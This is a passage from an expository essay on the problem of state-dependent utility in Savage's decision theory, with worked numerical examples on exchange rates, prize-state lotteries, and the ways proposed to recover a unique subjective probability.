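The total of h over the square is 1, so h can serve as a probability density. (If the total were different, we would first divide h by it.) The right-hand side is therefore the expected value of f/h under a new grand-world probability that weights each point by h. The ranking of acts stays the same, and the prize "m times h" now has the value m at every point.

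The new probability of the left half is the integral of h over that half. This equals 3/8, the same as the small-world probability. The small world is now a real microcosm by Savage's definition, and the problem "evaporates", in the words of the 1990 article.

The method needs h to be positive. Suppose that h is zero in the bottom half of the square and 1 + 2x in the top half. Its average along each vertical line is still 1/2 + x, so the small world looks the same as before. But dividing by h is impossible in the bottom half, and a probability weighted by h would assign that half zero, even though the person cares what she receives there. Using the average, 1/2 + x, as the unit solves both problems. It is positive everywhere and again gives the left half probability 3/8. Measured in this unit, each small-world prize has the same expected value along every vertical line. The restriction is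 therefore technical, as long as the average of h along each vertical line is positive.

The reinterpretation shows that the mismatch can arise even when neither description is coarser than the other, since the dollar and yen descriptions have the same three states. Savage missed this and presented the mismatch as a danger of simplifying. A person who could survey the entire grand world would still have to decide what to hold constant in it.

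It is harder to agree that the problem has gone away. Suppose a machine picks points from the square at random, and the person knows that it favours no region. About half of the points will fall on the left. A friend who infers this frequency from the person's bets for multiples of h will expect three points in eight. Changing the grand-world probability to 3/8 makes the two models agree, but the friend's forecast is still wrong. Savage judged the small world's probability by comparing it with the grand world's. After the reinterpretation, the grand world's probability could be either 1/2 or 3/8, and the person's preferences fit both equally well.

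Savage came close to this point when he admitted that the idea of a prize with truly constant value "takes the grand world pretty seriously", which he said a conversation with Francesco Brambilla had forced into his "reluctant mind". Multiples of h supply the constant prizes he wanted only if someone has already decided to call them constant. Seidenfeld and his co-authors later accepted this in a 1995 paper, describing state-independent utility as "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts", a phrase that Baccelli quotes with approval.

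Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made the same argument about constant prizes in *Small Worlds and State Dependent Utilities* (1992). The chapter was published after their 1990 article but belongs to an earlier stage of the work, because it appeared in *Bayesian Analysis in Statistics and Econometrics*, a volume of presentations from a December 1988 workshop in Bangalore. In the chapter they "hope to determine conditions" for a truly unique probability, and the 1990 article offers a theorem for that purpose, based on lotteries over combinations of a prize and a state. The chapter otherwise adds little to the article's case.

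### Losses that someone has to pay

The three returned to currencies in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (2013). Statisticians often choose between procedures by comparing losses, which they treat as pure numbers. But a loss has to be paid in some currency, and when several are available, the ranking of decisions can depend on which one the statistician uses and on the exchange rates between them. In a passage that Baccelli quotes, they doubted that one could treat probabilities "as if they had meaning independently of the utility".

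A small example with the same three exchange rates shows what can go wrong. A firm must accept one of two contracts.

| Contract | Loss at 100 yen | Loss at 125 yen | Loss at 150 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9 (900 yen) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | $7 (1,050 yen) |

With dollar losses and a probability of 1/3 for each rate, A has an expected loss of $3 and B of $2.33, so the firm should choose B. With yen losses and yen probabilities, the expected losses are 365 yen for A and 284 for B, so B is again better. But an analyst who converted the losses to yen and kept the probabilities at 1/3 would calculate expected losses of 300 yen for A and 350 for B, and would recommend A.

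The problem also arises without probabilities. Under the minimax rule, a person chooses the decision whose worst possible loss is smallest. The worst losses for A and B are 9 and 7 in dollars, so the person chooses B. In yen they are 900 and 1,050, so the person chooses A, although the contracts and payments are the same. In an expected-utility calculation, adjusting the probabilities could offset the change of currency. Minimax has no probabilities to adjust, so anyone who uses it must decide at the start which currency measures how bad a loss is.

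Dominance, by contrast, does not depend on the currency. If one decision never loses more than another and sometimes loses less, this remains true after both losses in each state are converted at that state's exchange rate. Statisticians call a decision admissible if no other decision dominates it, so the same decisions are admissible in dollars and in yen. Here both contracts are admissible, so the firm still has to choose between them.

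## Can a unique probability be recovered?

A person's bets fit any set of positive probabilities if her utilities can vary from state to state. Several authors have tried to single out one set as her real beliefs. Some describe the prizes differently, while others ask her questions that can't be settled by offering her bets.

### Describing the prizes more fully

Savage's remedy was to describe each prize so fully that its value could no longer depend on the state. In his picnic example, he replaced owning a bathing suit or a tennis racket with prizes such as "a refreshing swim with friends" and "sitting on a shadeless beach twiddling a brand-new tennis racket".

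Robert Aumann questioned this approach in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987. Besides the case of Mr. Smith and his wife's operation, he raised the problem of nonsensical acts, such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise" (quoted in Schipper (2016), *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*). Baccelli reports that Savage answered by redescribing the prizes again. Mr. Smith's prize becomes "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", instead of just $50. His grief no longer conflicts with P3 or P4, because it is now part of the prize.

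But Savage's proof requires a constant act for every prize, including an act that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that, in the picnic example, someone would have to sit on the shadeless beach and still enjoy the swim.

Schipper shows how common such acts are. Suppose a person can choose whether to own a firm, and either choice may bring her $100 or nothing. There are four states: both choices pay, only owning pays, only not owning pays, and neither pays. An act assigns $100 or nothing to each state, which makes 16 acts. Twelve of them, including both constant acts, assign some state a prize that neither choice yields in that state, such as $100 when neither pays.

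Leaving out the impossible acts makes the original problem worse. If "$50 and the operation has succeeded" can occur only when the operation succeeds, no act gives the same prize in two states. Any set of positive probabilities then fits the same preferences when combined with some utility that depends only on the prize. For example, Mr. Smith's bets also fit a 90% chance of survival if "x dollars and she lives" is worth 0.56x and "x dollars and she dies" is worth 2.5x. When the prizes were plain sums of money, requiring a state-independent utility at least singled out one probability, although it was the wrong one.

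Baccelli adds that redescription can excuse any preference, so no one could violate P3 or P4. Redescription also hides cases that economists want to study, such as people who value money differently when they are ill. Gaifman and Liu consider replacing each prize with an equally good sum of money, which one could pay in any state. They object that this gives up the main attraction of Savage's theory, its ability to deal with results other than money. The dollar and yen example also shows that money need not be constant in value.

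### Asking what is more likely

In his 1970 textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions*, the statistician Morris DeGroot avoided prizes. He treated the relation "at least as likely as" between events as basic instead of deriving it from bets. The person judging the events also compares them with the results of a random device, such as a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a dial. If she thinks an operation is exactly as likely to succeed as the pointer is to stop in a certain sector, her probability that it will succeed is that sector's share of the dial.

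The device makes the probability exact. Someone who says only that an exchange rate of 100 is more likely than 125, and 125 more likely than 150, could have probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, or of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

This method gives a unique probability however much the person's values vary with the state, but it no longer connects her probability to what she does. Baccelli explains that economists infer beliefs from preferences partly to make sure that the person is ready to act on those beliefs. Mr. Smith might tell his wife that her chance of survival is 90% to comfort her, and no bet could expose him, because his bets fit that figure as well as the one he believes. The decision theorist Robert Nau accepts this consequence. In a passage that Baccelli (2019) quotes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, he writes that true probability makes sense only as a basic concept, "revealed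 by unsubstantiated verbal reports". Shafer would probably have found this less troubling, since he thought people form probabilities by comparing their evidence with known chances.

### Letting a device pick the state

Another approach keeps preferences as the basic data but adds hypothetical ones. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, considered a person who ranks acts supposing that the states have given probabilities. They required these hypothetical preferences to be consistent with her actual ones.

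Baccelli notes that this version does not by itself identify her beliefs uniquely. Reweighting applies to the imagined bets as well, so we cannot tell from her answers whether she has adopted the given probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler's stronger version uses prize-state lotteries, in which an imagined device with known chances picks both the prize and the state. For example, it might give Mr. Smith a 50% chance of "$100 and she lives" and a 50% chance of "nothing and she dies". His beliefs about the operation do not matter, because the device determines the outcome.

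Theorem 2 of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's 1990 article shows how to obtain a unique probability from such comparisons. It uses acts whose result in each state is a lottery with known chances. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 1995) gives the example of an act that offers even chances of $10 and $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election. If they lose, it offers a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $10.

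The person ranks these acts, and she separately ranks prize-state lotteries. Both rankings must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. She must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must not be circular. Mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not change her preference between them. No option may be infinitely better than another.

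A consistency axiom connects the two rankings. Suppose two acts differ only in state s_i, where one gives lottery L and the other lottery M. She must prefer the first act exactly when she prefers "L in state s_i" to "M in state s_i" among the imagined options.

The proof starts with her ranking of acts, which yields a function W_i for each state. She ranks an act f by the sum over i of W_i(f(i)), where each W_i combines how likely she thinks the state is with how much prizes matter to her there. Her ranking of prize-state lotteries yields a function V(x, s_i), the value of having prize x in state s_i. The zero and unit of V are arbitrary but are the same for every state. By the consistency axiom, W_i and V(·, s_i) rank all lotteries in state s_i the same way, and two expected-utility functions that do this can differ only in zero and unit. So

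W_i(x) = a_i V(x, s_i) + c_i,

where a_i is positive if she cares which prize she gets in that state and does not think the state impossible. Adding up over the states gives the sum of a_i V(f(i), s_i), plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. Dividing by the sum of the a_k turns this into an expected value of V with probabilities

P(s_i) = a_i / (sum over k of a_k).

Changing the unit of V multiplies every a_i by the same number, which leaves P unchanged. This holds only because the imagined lotteries compare prizes across states. If each state had its own unit, one could rescale each a_i separately and get any positive probabilities.

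The person who bets on exchange rates is indifferent among bets that each pay one dollar if a particular rate occurs, so winning a dollar rather than nothing raises W_i by the same amount in every state. Suppose her imagined choices show that a dollar is worth 100, 125 and 150 units in the three states. The a_i are then proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, and the states' probabilities under P are 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703. If a dollar is instead worth the same to her in every state, each probability is 1/3.

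We can tell these two cases apart by asking her to compare two imagined options. One gives her a dollar for certain when the rate is 100. The other gives her a dollar with probability 2/3, and otherwise nothing, when the rate is 150. If getting nothing is worth zero to her at every rate, she is indifferent in the first case, because 2/3 of 150 is 100, and prefers the certain dollar in the second case.

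The method can also explain why someone is indifferent to what he receives in a state. Suppose Mr. Smith does not care what he wins if his wife dies. If he ranks "$100 and she dies" above "nothing and she dies", money would still matter to him, so he must think her death impossible. If he is also indifferent between these, the probability of her death remains undetermined. Karni and Schmeidler (2016), in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, therefore prove uniqueness only for probabilities conditional on the states in which the person is not indifferent among all prizes.

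### Are impossible choices evidence of belief?

Nobody can offer Mr. Smith a choice between "$100 and she lives" and "nothing and she dies". Baccelli distinguishes such comparisons from more ordinary ones. If two prize-state lotteries both give the states the probabilities a person already assigns to them, comparing the lotteries is like making a normal choice. If both give the states some other set of probabilities, the person's answer shows what they would choose with those beliefs. But the theorem also needs comparisons between lotteries whose state probabilities differ from each other, and no one can act on two conflicting sets of beliefs at once.

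Impossible choices are still easier to accept than impossible acts, because each prize-state pair could occur and people clearly have preferences between such pairs. Mr. Smith, for example, would rather his wife lived, although he can't choose whether she does.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond possible choices, at least when the person cannot influence the states. If her preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, reweighting ensures that many probabilities fit every choice she could make. If they violate the postulates, we may learn even less from her choices. He imagines someone for whom a sum x has utility x given one event, −x given another, √x given a third and −√x given a fourth. It is hard to see how anyone could use bets to compare the likelihoods of these events. Baccelli concludes that economists cannot both talk about people's beliefs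 and base all preferences on choices.

This is a good argument that choices are not enough, but it does not show that the imagined preferences are reliable. Suppose Mr. Smith exaggerates how much less he would enjoy money as a widower, and answers as if he would enjoy it a quarter as much rather than half. He still ranks lotteries within each state the same way, so he satisfies the consistency axiom, but the calculated probability of his wife's death rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Real bets can check his imagined preferences within each state, but not the comparison between states, on which the probability depends. That comparison depends on his own report, as DeGroot's judgments do. Someone who trusts such reports could ask him directly how likely his wife is to survive.

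### When a person can change the odds

As the economist Jacques Drèze suggested in 1961, some impossible choices become possible if the person can influence which state occurs. Influence usually makes beliefs harder to measure. An archer who will win $100 by missing a target may miss on purpose, so his bets do not show how good a shot he is. But a person's efforts to make one state more likely than another can show how much she wants that state to occur.

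Drèze and Rustichini (2004), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, proved a theorem about a person who can influence the probabilities of the states. For each act, she picks the best probability distribution from the set she can bring about. Her choices reveal this set uniquely if she can shift the probabilities in every direction, and only partly otherwise.

Reweighting is much harder to apply to a whole set of probabilities. Suppose a person can give two states the probabilities (1/2, 1/2) or (1/3, 2/3), and we reweight the states by factors of 1 and 2. The products are (1/2, 1), with a total of 3/2, and (1/3, 4/3), with a total of 5/3. Because the totals differ, no single number divides both pairs into probabilities that add up to one. Dividing each pair by its own total would change how the two pairs compare, and therefore her choices.

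The same arithmetic applies to some people who have no influence over events. Under maxmin expected utility, a person has a set of probabilities and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. Baccelli argues that theories other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem, and that under certain assumptions we can identify a person's beliefs even if the person has no influence over events. This does not help identify the beliefs of someone who satisfies Savage's postulates, because maxmin preferences generally violate them.

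A person's influence over the states may also fail to determine a unique probability. Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that a person may, like the manager who accepted a bonus, believe she has this influence and still satisfy every postulate. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, he extends the non-uniqueness to "act-dependent" representations, in which both the probabilities and the utility depend on which act she chooses.

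| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 2 | 32 |

If her utility equals the amount and the states have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, f is worth a sure 25 to her and g a sure 8. But she may believe that choosing f changes the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, while the effort changes her utility to the square root of the amount. Her expected utility is then (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, the utility of a sure 25. Choosing g might change the probabilities to 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and her utility to the base-2 logarithm of the amount. Her expected utility is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3, the utility of a sure 8.

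In both cases the change in utility cancels the benefit of better odds. Such a pair exists for every act that is not constant. Her bets therefore do not show whether she thinks she can influence the states, let alone how likely she thinks they are.

### Theories that need fewer constant prizes

The statistician Herman Rubin gave up trying to separate belief from utility. His 1987 article, *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior*, keeps the two combined, as they are in W_i. The combined values are enough for making decisions, even after new information arrives. If the person learns that the exchange rate will not be 125, she drops that term from the sum and compares acts by the other two. Baccelli agrees that such values predict much of the behaviour that interests economists, but he objects that relying on them means giving up the goal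 of identifying beliefs. Mrs. Smith wants to know how likely she is to survive, and she cannot learn this from Rubin's combined values.

Gaifman and Liu keep a separate probability but need only two constant acts, one better than the other. The worse act, c0, has utility 0 and the better one, c1, has utility 1. Bets that pay c1 if an event occurs and c0 if it does not yield a probability for every event, by Savage's method. For any act f ranked between the two, there is an event E such that the person is indifferent between f and a bet that gives c1 if E occurs and c0 otherwise. The utility of f is the probability of E. Because the theory needs only two constant acts, the person does not have to imagine making a good six-egg omelette with a rotten egg. But it covers only acts with finitely many prizes, which Gaifman and Liu consider enough for any decision a person actually faces.

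Their theory removes most of the impossible acts, but the probability still depends on which two acts count as constant. In the example with three exchange rates, the probability changes if c1 is 100 yen instead of a dollar.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without constant acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he assigned both probabilities and values to propositions, and required the value of a proposition to be the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their conditional probabilities. A coarse outcome therefore has the expected value of its more detailed versions. When Carl considers investing in the Himalayan tour company, "I invest and it succeeds" has a value of 6.4, because success makes good weather on Everest more likely. The simple model gives the same answer as the detailed one, but Carl must already have thought about the weather to calculate the 6.4.

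Coarse and fine models agree in Jeffrey's theory, but the probabilities may still not be unique. Suppose three equally likely possibilities have values 1, 0 and −1. If each possibility's probability is multiplied by 1 plus half its value, and its value is divided by the same factor, the new probabilities and values represent the same preferences as the old ones.

| Possibility | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
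|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Neutral | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

The new figures rank every proposition as before. For instance, "good or neutral" falls in value from 1/2 to 2/5 but remains better than "neutral" and worse than "good". Jeffrey's axioms give a unique probability only if values have no upper or lower limit. James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), also gives coarse outcomes their conditional expected values. To make the probability unique, he adds judgments about which events are more likely, the same kind of evidence DeGroot relies on.

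### Shared and incomplete preferences

State-dependent utilities also arise when two people try to agree. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80%, Ben thinks it is 20%, and they value prizes differently. They want a joint ranking that respects every preference they share. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in a theorem restated in their 1995 paper, proved that if Ann and Ben rank at least one pair of prizes the same way, no compromise with a single probability and a state-independent utility can do this. The only rankings of that kind that respect all their shared preferences are Ann's own and Ben's own.

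Adding their expected utilities respects every shared preference, but the sum gives Ann's tastes 80% of the weight if it rains and 20% if it doesn't, so its utility varies with the state even though neither Ann's nor Ben's does. The difficulty returns if Ann and Ben must also agree about prize-state lotteries. Each values a prize equally in rain and sunshine, so a compromise between their imagined rankings must give Ann's tastes the same weight in both, which violates the consistency axiom. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that even with state-dependent utilities, a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

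The 1995 paper drops the assumption that a person can compare every pair of acts. Seidenfeld and colleagues represent her by a set of probability and utility pairs, and she prefers one act to another only when all the pairs agree. Ann and Ben's shared preferences are a special case in which the set contains just two pairs, so it includes 80% and 20% as probabilities of rain but no values between them. The paper's axioms guarantee only that utilities are almost state-independent, meaning that the value of a lottery varies by no more than a chosen small amount across states that together have a high probability.
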